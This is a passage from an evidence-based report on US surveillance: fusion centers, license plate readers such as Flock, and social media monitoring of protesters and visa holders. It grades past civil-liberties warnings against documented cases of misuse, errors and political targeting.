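Some of this criticism was fair. The newest drafts were two and a half years old when the study appeared. The sample also included only what DHS staff wrote for federal readers, so it provided little evidence about the alerts that centers sent to local police. A warning about a new type of bank-card theft may be very useful to a sheriff even if it is irrelevant to counterterrorism.

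The argument about terrorism cases was weaker, because the subcommittee had checked the success stories DHS gave it, including the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway and the 2010 attempt to bomb Times Square. Fusion centers had contributed to the investigations, but the subcommittee could not confirm that their help was as important as DHS claimed, and could not rule out that police would have provided it anyway.

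### The files hacked in 2020

In June 2020 a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published hundreds of thousands of police files, some of them from the FBI and DHS, under the name "BlueLeaks". Hackers had taken them from a private web company that worked for fusion centers. German and Stanley had feared this kind of data breach.

The leak came less than four weeks after police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, so some of the bulletins about the protests that followed were very recent. The detection delay was exceptionally short because of when the hackers happened to act.

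In December 2022 the Brennan Center described what the leaked files and press reports had revealed about the centers:

- Minnesota's center passed on an FBI source's warning of a car bomb but removed the language showing that an analyst doubted it. No such attack took place.
- Northern California's center sent warnings about Black Lives Matter rallies to some 14,000 police officers, without any specific threat.
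- The center in Austin, Texas, reported on a Juneteenth celebration, a meditation circle and candlelight vigils, and shared the reports with the CIA and immigration authorities, among others.
- Maine's center circulated a federal alert about piles of bricks left for rioters, which came from a far-right social media account.

The Brennan Center concluded that fusion centers had "long produced flawed analysis" and had abused their powers to monitor lawful protest. It also found little sign that they had helped federal counterterrorism or reduced serious crime. German co-wrote the report with two others, so it isn't an independent check on his 2007 warning. But much of its evidence consists of the centers' own documents, which readers can judge for themselves.

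The report also supports the fear that companies would use the centers against their critics. During the 2016 protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline, North Dakota's center belonged to a task force that also included a security contractor for the pipeline company. The contractor's staff infiltrated protest groups and compiled files on individual protesters. In Oregon, activists alleged in a lawsuit that the state's center had worked with a sheriff's unit funded entirely by a company that wanted to build a gas pipeline.

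The evidence that soldiers would take on police work is weaker. In 2009 activists in Washington State discovered that a member of their antiwar network was a civilian Army employee who had been informing on them, and that police had received some of his information. He worked for a military base, not a fusion center.

### A whistleblower in Maine

George Loder, a Maine state trooper, worked on an FBI terrorism task force until his supervisors recalled him in 2018 and assigned him to the state's fusion center. He sued in 2020, saying they had punished him for objecting to illegal data collection.

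Evidence at the trial concerned the center's activity report, an internal log of its staff's work. The log contained the names and birth dates of counselors at a summer camp that promotes peace, and details about someone who had testified at a public hearing on a disputed power line. The center's privacy officer testified that he didn't know in detail what the log contained.

The state police replied that the log was not a criminal intelligence database, so the federal rule requiring reasonable suspicion did not apply. Their lawyer said that no other witness had supported Loder's concerns. In December 2022 the jury awarded Loder $300,000, according to the Bangor Daily News (2022). The jury found only that the police had retaliated against him, not that the data collection was illegal. Two weeks later, Maine Public (2022) reported that the police would seek an outside review of whether the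 unit was violating federal privacy rules.

The state's defense is close to what German and Stanley meant by policy shopping, because whether a privacy rule protected the camp counselors depended on how the police labeled the file. Access to records also varies from state to state. Virginia exempted its center from the state's open-records law in 2008. In Florida, a reporter obtained one center's list of intelligence reports under state law but had to sue another agency for similar records, according to The Nation's *How Homeland Security Blurs Jurisdictions*.

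### Immigration and protest since 2024

S.T.O.P. (2024), a report from a privacy group in New York, said that fusion centers give immigration agents access to police databases and facial recognition that they could not otherwise use for deportations. It also accused some local officers of referring suspects to immigration agents when the officers lacked the evidence to bring charges. If this is right, the centers help officials get around state and local laws that protect immigrants. But this is an advocacy group's finding, and no public audit has measured how often it happens.

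The newest evidence of political targeting comes from President Trump's second term. In September 2025 Trump declared antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organization, and then issued NSPM-7, a wider memorandum on political violence. The Intercept's *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump’s NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (2026) described bulletins that fusion centers wrote in the following months.

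A 28-page bulletin from the Miami area reproduced Trump's order in full and relied heavily on right-wing commentators. It described the National Lawyers Guild, whose members observe protests and defend protesters in court, as antifa's legal representative. It also told police that protesters used inflatable animal costumes as propaganda.

In December 2025, the Dallas center issued a brief in response to a criminal case in which prosecutors accused a small left-wing group of planning bombings in California. The brief also named two pro-Palestinian groups with no apparent link to the plot. The center acknowledged that none of the groups was known to be active in Dallas, but it urged local police to monitor extremist groups' social media from fake accounts.

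The White House said its policy was aimed at "organized political violence and domestic terrorism". That purpose is legitimate, and the Dallas brief began with an alleged plot of that kind, but it doesn't explain the interest in costumes or in groups that happened to share the suspects' politics. In *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, Patel (2026) argued that Trump had turned the whole system of cooperation between federal and local police against his opponents. Two bulletins from 80 centers are too few to establish that. Many of the other documents The Intercept obtained concerned routine matters such as stolen card data. It isn't known whether police in Miami or Dallas acted on the advice.

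Some of this predates the second term. In July 2018, DHS and several fusion centers listed black and red clothing and the use of public transportation among the signs of possible anarchist violence at protests. The targets have not always been on the left, as the Missouri report shows. Centers seem to focus on whatever threat worries officials at the time, which makes them easy for a president to influence even though the states run them.

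### Bad intelligence or effective repression?

The best-documented failure of fusion centers, as the Senate study found, is that they produced a great deal of poor information. Press coverage and campaigns against the centers have mostly presented them as a threat to dissent. There is little proof, however, that a center's report led police to arrest someone for their politics or break up a lawful group, and nothing made public about the centers resembles the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

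German and Stanley correctly predicted false leads and wasted money, but they were wrong about the main cause. They expected computers to search huge collections of data and flag innocent people, but most of the documented errors came from officers and analysts who wrote reports about rumors, ordinary behavior or political opinions.

The imbalance in the evidence may also reflect detection bias. Senate staff could grade 610 reports by reading them. Measuring repression would require tracing thousands of bulletins to the officers who received them and finding out whom those officers then stopped, watched or charged, which nobody has done. The Brennan Center thought the bulletins had probably contributed to heavy-handed policing of protests. This is plausible, since an officer who has just read about a car bomb will approach a crowd differently, but it remains an inference.

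Poor information can harm innocent people even if no one uses it. The camp counselors in Maine, for example, had their names in a police file.

### Verdicts

The table covers the 2007 report and the 2008 update. It leaves out the expansion from terrorism to all crimes, which had already happened when German and Stanley wrote. The last row is an official claim about safety rather than abuse.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
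|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ACLU | Staff will choose the laws that restrict them least | Centers will follow privacy laws | Maine's log fell outside the federal rule, according to police; immigration agents reportedly gained access to local data | 2022–24 | Partly confirmed |
| 2007 | ACLU | Private involvement will raise the risk of a data breach | None | Hackers took files from a contractor | 2020 | Confirmed |
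| 2007 | ACLU | Companies could use the centers against their critics | None | Cooperation with pipeline companies' contractors; some of it only alleged | By 2022 | Partly confirmed |
| 2007 | ACLU | Soldiers in the centers could drift into police work | Their role is limited | An Army employee informed on activists, but not for a center | 2009 | Not confirmed |
| 2007 | ACLU | Data mining will flag many innocent people | Data will not go into one warehouse | Known errors came mostly from people, not computers | None | Not confirmed |
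| 2007 | ACLU | Police will waste time and money on false leads | None | 31 percent of drafts canceled; false alarms in 2020 | 2012–20 | Confirmed |
| 2007 | ACLU | Secrecy will hide incompetence and misconduct | None | Much of the evidence came from leaks and a whistleblower | 2009–22 | Confirmed |
| 2007–08 | ACLU | The centers could bring a new wave of spying on lawful politics | None | Reports on voters, protesters and lawyers, but no known campaign to destroy a group | 2009–26 | Partly confirmed |
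| 2008 | ACLU | Reports on innocent people will dominate investigators' work | None | Many useless reports, but no measure of the time they took | 2012 | Partly confirmed |
| 2008 | ACLU | Suspicious activity reports will invite racial profiling | None | Reports on Muslims' lawful activities, but no national count | 2012 | Partly confirmed |
| 2008 | ACLU | The system could create a total surveillance society | None | Wide data sharing, but far from total | None | Not confirmed |
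| 2007 | DHS Secretary Michael Chertoff | Assurance: the federal government does not intend to control the centers | n/a | States and cities still run them, though some echo the White House | By 2022 | Confirmed |
| 2022 | Maine State Police | Assurance: the center's record-keeping is legal | n/a | The jury did not decide the question | None | Not yet testable |
| 2012 | Senate Homeland Security Committee | The centers played a significant role in many terrorism cases | n/a | They helped in some, but nobody has shown that the help was significant | 2012 | Partly confirmed |

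## License plate readers, 2010 to 2026

Fusion centers were among the first to pool records of where people drive. Maryland's center collected more than 85 million license plate records in 2012, according to the ACLU's *You Are Being Tracked* (2013). Nearly all of them concerned drivers not suspected of a crime. Since then, there have been far more known cases of officials using plate readers to spy on lovers and relatives than of officials using the NSA's systems to do so. The NSA's inspector general counted 12 cases involving the agency's systems.

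### How the system works

1. A camera on a patrol car, pole or bridge photographs every passing vehicle.
2. Software finds the license plate in the picture and converts it to text.
3. The system compares the plate with "hot lists", for example of stolen cars and people wanted on warrants, and alerts an officer if it finds a match.
4. It stores the picture, plate number, time and place, even if nothing matched.
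5. Officers can later search the stored records for one plate, or for every vehicle that passed a particular spot.

Most of the controversy is about storing and searching the plate records. In Maryland in early 2012, about 1 in 500 plates scanned matched a hot list, and 97 percent of those matches were for registration problems or missed emissions tests. Of every million plates scanned, 47 had a possible link to something more serious.

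Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, now dominates the market. It has more than 120,000 cameras, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Police can search its database by plate number or by details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. Each agency can share its records with chosen agencies, its own state or the whole country, so one search can cover thousands of agencies' cameras. Flock's audit logs do not record what a search found.

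Flock's standard retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven. Agencies can set a different period.

### What the ACLU predicted in 2013

The ACLU based its report on 26,000 pages of records from 293 police departments and state agencies. It made seven checkable claims:

- Police will be able to combine sightings into a detailed picture of someone's life over months or years.
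- Anyone with access could track a boss, a former wife or a romantic rival.
- Police could identify people merely because they attended a protest.
- Officials could use the records against political opponents, or to find a journalist's sources.
- Police could target whole communities because of their religion or ethnicity.
- An agency that shares its records can lose any say over how others use them.
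- People who feel constantly watched will become more cautious about speech and association.

Some of the abuses the ACLU warned about had already happened. British police had put an antiwar protester's car on a hot list, and New York officers had reportedly driven plate readers past mosques to record who attended. So the ACLU was predicting that known abuses would spread, which is easier than predicting new ones.

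Police departments replied that they would use the data only for proper purposes. Many banned personal searches but had few other restrictions. The policy in Scarsdale, New York, said that use of the readers was "only limited by the officer's imagination".

### Officers who tracked people they knew

The largest public list of cases is Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute is a public interest law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, and it compiles the list from news reports and public records. In early September 2026 the list had 197 incidents:

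| Type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Stalking of partners, rivals or relatives | 56 |
| Other personal or unspecified misuse | 89 |
| Errors by cameras or officers | 31 |
| Other misuse, such as unauthorized sharing | 21 |

Many entries are allegations that no court has decided, and they vary greatly in seriousness. A Georgia sheriff's office demoted a deputy for looking up himself. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his former girlfriend and people she knew. In Stow, Massachusetts, an officer allegedly used Flock to stalk a former partner who said she had changed her identity to escape him. She found out from a website that lets people check whether their plates appear in published search logs.

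The ACLU correctly warned that officers would misuse license plate readers for personal reasons, but it deserves only modest credit because officers had already misused older police databases in the same way. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes the criminologist Ian Adams, who said "anyone with policing experience" could have foreseen the problem.

### Wrongful stops

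In 2013 the ACLU noted that matches are not always accurate, but it did not include wrongful stops among the dangers it described. In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a "7" as a "2". Officers detained an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years about cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony. The cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of those alerts.

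Other errors come from the people using the readers. After a crash killed three people in Florida in October 2025, investigators searched Flock's records for a black Dodge Durango and found one nearby. They charged its owner with eight felonies, and she spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged.

Such cases are not rule-breaking unless officers ignored a rule about checking the plate, but they still harm people whom nobody meant to watch.

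### Why so many cases surfaced in 2026

Entries for stalking and personal misuse rose sharply in 2026, but entries for errors did not. The institute dates each case from when the misuse began or, if that is unknown, from the first public report.

| | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking and other personal misuse | 3 | 3 | 13 | 29 | 97 |
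| Errors | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The most likely explanation is detection bias. Drivers whom police hold at gunpoint know it immediately and may tell a reporter or a lawyer, but people whose plates an officer looks up usually don't find out unless someone reads the logs, which few people did before 2026. Some of the rise may be real, since Flock's network was also growing, but growth alone would probably have increased the errors too.

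Georgia accounts for 68 of the 197 incidents. The wave of incidents there followed the release of a new auditing tool, which Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) announced that April. The tool alerts a department when someone's searches look unusual compared with the department's normal use. Croft's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reported that residents were also protesting against the cameras at local government meetings.

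Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after an audit, and state investigators arrested them in July. DeKalb County suspended eight employees, and Savannah fired six. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, said, "The safeguards worked." But they worked late in some places, such as Polk County, where a former officer faces charges over searches from 2024 and 2025.

Cases of police misusing license plate readers are easier to find in Georgia because state prosecutors can charge officers with that specific crime and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation announces the arrests. Georgia's police are not necessarily worse than others.

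The count also varies by source. Woodard (2026), in *Georgia Cops Keep Getting Arrested And Fired For Illegally Using Flock Cameras*, counted 17 Georgia officers in July. In mid-November, WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) said the station had reported on at least 40 who were arrested or investigated. That is fewer than the institute had listed two months earlier, partly because the institute also includes dispatchers and other civilian staff.

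Some cases came to light without an audit. Sheriff's officials in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy after a reporter asked about his searches. Milwaukee police assigned a detective to investigate an officer accused of tracking a woman he was dating, then found that the detective had allegedly misused the system too.

Only about a third of Flock's police customers had turned on the auditing tool before the company announced in August that it would become mandatory, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. The rest have until the end of 2026. If better detection explains most of the surge in known cases, they should rise again as those agencies start checking.

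### Immigration searches

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police around the country were searching Flock's records for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Such searches are legal in some states, but Washington State bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) requested search logs and sharing settings from 48 police agencies in the state. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) identified three ways that immigration authorities got access:

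- At least eight agencies shared their records directly with the Border Patrol.
- The Border Patrol searched the records of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it.
- Some local officers, in Washington and elsewhere, ran searches on behalf of immigration agencies.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in June 2025 that sharing was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision". At the time, Flock was running a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. The activist site Have I Been Flocked later cited a Flock blog post dating the pilot from May 9 to August 24. On August 25, Langley conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He described the pilots as limited and aimed at crimes such as human trafficking.

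UWCHR could not determine whether the ten departments had unknowingly turned on nationwide sharing or Flock had given the Border Patrol access without asking them. Either way, the departments had lost control of their records, as the ACLU had warned. The ACLU did not include deportation in its 2013 list of dangers, but UWCHR warned in a December 2022 report that plate readers could be used both to enforce immigration law and to prosecute people who seek abortions.

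### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". One covered a week of records from 17,684 cameras, and the other covered a month of records from 83,345 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

404 Media reported the larger search later that month. Sheriff Adam King replied that the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock said she was a missing person and never under criminal investigation, and called reports to the contrary purposely misleading.

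Court and police records that EFF obtained contradict much of this. The lead detective swore in an affidavit that he was working on a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner had reported her to deputies more than two weeks after she took abortion pills. Deputies collected his photographs and the envelope the pills came in, then asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it.

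About a week later, the woman came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Deputies thought she wanted to explain the abortion, and they read her text messages about it. Prosecutors later charged her partner over the alleged assault.

The best evidence for the sheriff's account is a report by the sergeant who ran the searches. He wrote that colleagues had told him about a large amount of blood and that he was worried the partner had hurt the woman. But he wrote the report almost a month after the searches, when the story was already national news, and the lead detective's affidavit does not mention blood. The sergeant may well have been concerned for her safety, but the claim that she was never under investigation is false.

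The public learned of the search very quickly, within about three weeks, because other police departments' logs also recorded it and reporters could request those logs.

### Protesters, critics and Romani people

The Electronic Frontier Foundation also studied logs of more than 12 million Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests, a tiny share of the total. Some of these may have concerned real crimes, such as an assault at a rally, but the notes in the logs are usually too short to tell.

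In a separate analysis, the foundation found that more than 80 agencies had used terms for Romani people, including a slur, in hundreds of searches. In many of these searches, the agencies listed no suspected crime. This is good evidence of ethnic profiling, but it doesn't show that police placed cameras to monitor a whole community, as the ACLU had feared.

A few cases more directly involve retaliation or political targeting. In Akron, Ohio, a police analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticized the police, and entered "activist recording" as the reason. Police in Lenexa, Kansas, allegedly tracked a writer after he published a column criticizing them. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against one of them.

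These cases resemble the ACLU's scenarios on a smaller scale. In one, a mayor uses plate records to expose a challenger's affair. In another, police officials photograph cars outside a newspaper to find out which officers are talking to it. No known American case matches either scenario.

### What the logs cannot show

An audit log is useful only if officers give honest and specific reasons for their searches. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the logs of 230,000 searches made over two years. The three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which together made up nearly a third of the searches. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la", and nobody noticed. "Stolen" is a valid reason to look for a car, but nobody can check it without a case number.

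Flock has tried to block improper searches by screening the reasons officers enter. According to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, officers soon realized that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, but this just lets officers pick from a list of acceptable answers. From 2027, Flock will require a case number for every search except in emergencies. This should help, although an officer could enter a number from an unrelated case.

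The abortion search and many of the immigration searches became known only because officers typed frank reasons for them. After so much publicity, officers are likely to be more discreet, so the number of searches marked "ICE" or "protest" could fall even if such searches continue.

Search logs are better at revealing repeated misuse than isolated misuse. Software can easily flag an officer who searches for the same plate 165 times, as one did in Deer Park, Texas, but it is much less likely to flag a single search for a neighbor's car.

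Someone also has to read the logs. When UWCHR asked Sedro-Woolley, Washington, for its audit reports, the city said it had none because it had never run any.

### Can anyone calculate a misuse rate?

Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) describes publicly reported misuse as "rare" across more than 6,000 agencies and 140,000 monthly users. It argues that other police databases have the same problem and that permanent logs make misconduct easier to catch. The point about logs is fair, since a detective who follows a former girlfriend in his own car leaves no such record.

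Testing the claim of rarity requires a figure for all searches. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimated that an agency in the nationwide network would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. That is 15.6 million in two years. The rate then depends almost entirely on what counts as misuse:

| What counts as misuse | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each stalking or personal-misuse incident, counted once | 145 | 1 in 108,000 |
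| Each search in the seven largest cases with a specific figure | About 19,600 | 1 in 800 |
| Out-of-state searches of San Francisco's records | More than 1.6 million | About 1 in 10 |

The institute lists the San Francisco searches because California restricts sharing plate data with other states. Most of the searches may have been for ordinary police work.

Both the numerators and the denominator are unreliable. The first two numerators include only people who have been caught or accused, and most agencies had not turned on the auditing tool at the time. The incident counts also cover different periods. The denominator comes from an activist's estimate and leaves out searches that agencies run only on their own cameras. Norfolk alone averaged about 2,200 searches a week. Flock says its users access the system "millions of times each month", but an access is not necessarily a search.

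A rate per person is slightly more informative. The 145 incidents amount to about one for every 1,000 monthly users. The true rate is probably higher because much misuse goes unnoticed, and no public national audit has checked a random sample of searches against case files.

### Benefits, cancellations and court rulings

Police credit plate readers with finding missing people, stolen cars and violent suspects. They used Flock cameras in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. The effect on overall crime is less certain. Ingraham (2026), who works for the Institute for Justice, a group that opposes searches without warrants, argued in *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?* that the limitations of a recent study prevent firm conclusions. Individual successes cannot settle the question either, because police might have solved some of those cases without the cameras.

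More than 50 agencies or local governments canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or turned off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker run by the campaign group DeFlock. That is less than 1 percent of the number of agencies that use Flock. Some cities that left have signed with a competitor, Axon, so canceling a contract doesn't always end plate reading. This report therefore doesn't count the ACLU's warnings as "averted".

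Courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to use license plate reader data. In January 2026, Norfolk-area residents said they would appeal a decision upholding the city's cameras. In October, a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search violated the Fourth Amendment. Cameras had recorded a woman's car more than 50 times in a month, which let a deputy trace her from Missouri toward the California border and back. The judge called this "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence, 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

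The Oklahoma case is also the best test of the ACLU's claim about detailed tracking. Fifty sightings in a month are enough to show a long road trip, but they average fewer than two a day. Flock's standard retention period is also now much shorter than the months or years the ACLU feared.

### Verdicts

The table scores the seven claims from 2013. It leaves out UWCHR's 2022 warning, which came long after plate readers were in wide use and is best known from UWCHR's own follow-up. Counting it would favor the critics. The assurances include Flock's statements because police and cities relied on them.

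| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | ACLU | Police can build a detailed picture of someone's movements over months or years | Police will use the data only for proper purposes | More than 50 sightings of one car in a month | 2026 | Partly confirmed |
| 2013 | ACLU | People with access could track partners, bosses and rivals | Same | 145 incidents of stalking or other personal misuse, many still only alleged | By 2026 | Confirmed |
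| 2013 | ACLU | Police could identify people for attending a protest | Same | Hundreds of searches connected to protests, some possibly about crimes | 2025 | Partly confirmed |
| 2013 | ACLU | Officials could use the records against opponents or journalists' sources | Same | Searches for an activist and allegedly a columnist, but no known case involving an election or a source | 2025–26 | Partly confirmed |
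| 2013 | ACLU | Police could target whole religious or ethnic communities | Same | Hundreds of searches with terms for Romani people | 2025 | Partly confirmed |
| 2013 | ACLU | Agencies that share records can lose control of them | None | Border Patrol searches that departments had not explicitly authorized | 2025 | Confirmed |
| 2013 | ACLU | People who feel watched will avoid lawful speech and association | None | No public measure for plate readers | None | Not yet testable |
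| 2013 | Police departments | Assurance: they will use the data only for proper purposes | n/a | Repeated personal misuse | By 2026 | Not confirmed |
| 2025 | Langley | Assurance: sharing is a local decision, not Flock's | n/a | Flock admitted inaccurate statements and a pilot with border agents | 2025 | Not confirmed |
| 2025 | King | Assurance: the Texas woman was never under investigation | n/a | The lead detective described a death investigation | 2025 | Not confirmed |
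| 2026 | Flock | Assurance: reported misuse is rare | n/a | A surge of cases, but no sound rate | None | Not yet testable |

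## Social media monitoring, 2010 to 2026

People who post online usually want an audience, so social media is an easy place to look for the government's critics. It has also helped produce the strongest evidence of political targeting since the Church Committee. In September 2025, after a trial, a federal judge found that officials had tried to deport foreign students and professors because of their pro-Palestinian speech. The government has appealed.

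Agencies use social media in five main ways:

- They read public posts, which requires no warrant.
- They buy software that gathers posts and sorts them by keyword, place or person.
- They set up fake accounts to research people. Customs and Border Protection calls this "masked monitoring", according to The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets*.
- They require visa applicants to list their accounts. The State Department began asking nearly all of its roughly 15 million yearly applicants in 2019.
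- They order companies to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

### The warnings of 2012 and 2019

By early 2010 DHS was paying General Dynamics, a defense contractor, to monitor news sites and social media. EPIC sued for the records and received 285 pages. In *Statement for the Record of The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)*, Rotenberg and McCall (2012) told a House subcommittee that the contract called for reports that "reflect adversely" on the government. A model report in a DHS handbook for analysts summarized Michigan residents' objections to housing Guantanamo detainees in a local prison.

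Rotenberg and McCall argued that the program recorded lawful dissent and would discourage it. They warned that DHS could build files on bloggers and activists because its rule against collecting personal information had an exception for reporters. They also expected DHS to share the records with state and foreign partners and to spread errors, because nobody had to verify the posts.

DHS told the subcommittee that the program complied with the Privacy Act and the First Amendment, according to Federal News Network's *DHS defends social media monitoring program*. Its chief privacy officer, Mary Ellen Callahan, said officials had rejected one of the documents EPIC cited. "The only place it exists is in my files," she said, according to FCW's *Lawmakers worried about possible 'chilling effect' of DHS social monitoring* (2012). The contract included the phrase "reflect adversely," but press offices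 also collect bad coverage of their agencies, so the wording alone doesn't prove that DHS was looking for critics.

The second founding document came from the Brennan Center. Patel, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media Monitoring*, pieced together the department's programs from contracts, privacy notices and press reports. Much of their report describes what DHS was already doing, but it also contains predictions:

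- Vague standards will let officials discriminate against people for their political or religious views.
- Officials could turn a traveler away because of something a friend posted.
- Sharing the information with other agencies will make improper targeting more likely.
- Continuous monitoring of foreigners inside the United States will expand.
- Checking millions of visa applicants' accounts will seldom identify a threat.
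- Applicants, and their relatives and friends, will censor themselves.
- Automated tools will misread many posts.
- If DHS adopts a leaked draft proposal, it will continuously monitor young Muslim men.

### Protesters and journalists, 2014 to 2020

In October 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published records about Geofeedia, a Chicago company whose software let police search posts by location. Geofeedia had special access to data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and claimed more than 500 police and public safety customers. It advertised its coverage of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after an officer killed Michael Brown in 2014. It also said that police in Baltimore had run photos from social media through facial recognition during the 2015 unrest and arrested people in the crowd who had outstanding warrants.

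Geofeedia was openly selling police a way to watch demonstrations. As a company selling software, it had reason to exaggerate, and not all of this monitoring was aimed at lawful protest, since some people in Baltimore were burning buildings. The three platforms cut off Geofeedia's data, and it soon laid off about half its staff. Police could still read posts themselves or buy other software, so the platforms' decision did not end the monitoring.

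In January 2019, US border officials compiled a list of 59 people connected with migrant caravans, 40 of them US citizens. Its title included the words "Organizers, Coordinators, Instigators and Media". Several of its photographs came from social media profiles, and it identified three Americans as administrators of a Facebook page supporting the caravans. The list leaked to a San Diego television station that March. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that officials had legitimate reasons for flagging the people they did, but no genuine basis for asking Mexico to refuse entry to 14 of the Americans.

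DHS also monitored ordinary protests. A private intelligence firm gave it information on more than 600 demonstrations planned for June 2018 against the separation of migrant families. Patel and colleagues recount that DHS called the information "unsolicited" but distributed it widely.

The clearest case involving journalists occurred in July 2020, during protests in Portland, Oregon. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office sent police and other agencies three reports summarizing tweets by Mike Baker of The New York Times and Benjamin Wittes, editor of the website Lawfare. Both had published leaked, unclassified department documents. The Washington Post revealed the reports within days. The acting secretary, Chad Wolf, ordered the office to stop collecting information on the press, and its chief, Brian Murphy, lost his post.

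DHS lawyers then reviewed the office's work in Portland and found that it had rushed inexperienced, poorly trained staff into monitoring social media. Staff had also compiled background reports on protesters, and Murphy had told them to describe the violence as inspired by antifa despite analysts' doubts. Poor training may explain some of this, but the reports on Baker and Wittes were about their journalism, so they meet the definition of political targeting. Nobody is known to have investigated either man further.

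### Does screening visa applicants' accounts work?

DHS tested social media screening in six pilot programs in 2016. Its inspector general found in February 2017 that the department had not measured whether the programs worked. The department's immigration service had tried to evaluate the screening, which had performed poorly. In three of the four programs for refugees, the accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had flagged. Staff often couldn't tell whether an account belonged to the applicant. Across about 12,000 refugees and 1,500 applicants for other immigration benefits, they found the information helpful in only "a small number of cases".

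Terrorists are so rare that a sample of this size might contain none, and a pilot can't measure how many are deterred from applying. The pilots' failure to learn anything about applicants who had already been flagged as concerns therefore matters more than their low overall yield. The pilots also did little visible harm, as none of the 1,500 benefit applicants was denied mainly because of social media.

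Later officials also doubted that collecting social media account names was useful. In 2021 the White House office that reviews federal forms rejected a DHS plan to collect more of them because the department had not shown that they would be useful. Documents released in 2023 showed that intelligence officials had concluded that the names the State Department already collected added little or nothing to its screening for terrorism. The White House office has since approved a policy nearly identical to one it had rejected, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing for the records and hosts *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on its website.

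A traveler whose posts are misread can be refused entry. In 2012 border agents in Los Angeles turned away a British man who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", slang for partying there. In August 2019, three months after the Brennan Center's report, officers in Boston refused entry to Ismail Ajjawi, a Palestinian student on his way to Harvard. He said an officer had shouted at him about his friends' political posts. Officials said only that they had found him inadmissible, and they let him in ten days later.

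### Visa revocations over speech

In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to cancel the visas of students it accused of supporting Hamas. Axios reported that officials would use AI to search tens of thousands of social media accounts. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he might have revoked more than 300 visas. In August the department said it was continuously vetting all 55 million people who held US visas.

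The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrests and deportations. At a two-week trial that July, Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official in ICE's investigative branch, gave the main evidence on how officials chose people. In March, DHS had ordered his office to review everyone named by Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel website that lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of hatred. Hatch's team produced 100 to 200 reports on protesters, a task nobody had given him before 2025, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Used a Transnational Crime Unit to Secretly Target Pro-Palestinian Campus*. He testified that "most" of the names came from the website, and that analysts had moved from terrorism and cybercrime work to keep up, according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian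 campus activists unlawful*.

One of the reports was about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student at Tufts University whom masked agents had arrested on the street. According to Reason (2025), Judge William Young found no evidence that she had done anything except criticize Israel and her university's investments, partly through a student organization. DHS analysts had tried to connect her to another group, which she did not belong to.

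The use of AI remains an allegation. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) lists it among the plaintiffs' claims, but sworn testimony described human analysts working through names on a website. The analysts also looked at more than social media. Öztürk was targeted for an opinion article in a student newspaper, and Canary Mission also profiled people for signing letters or organizing encampments.

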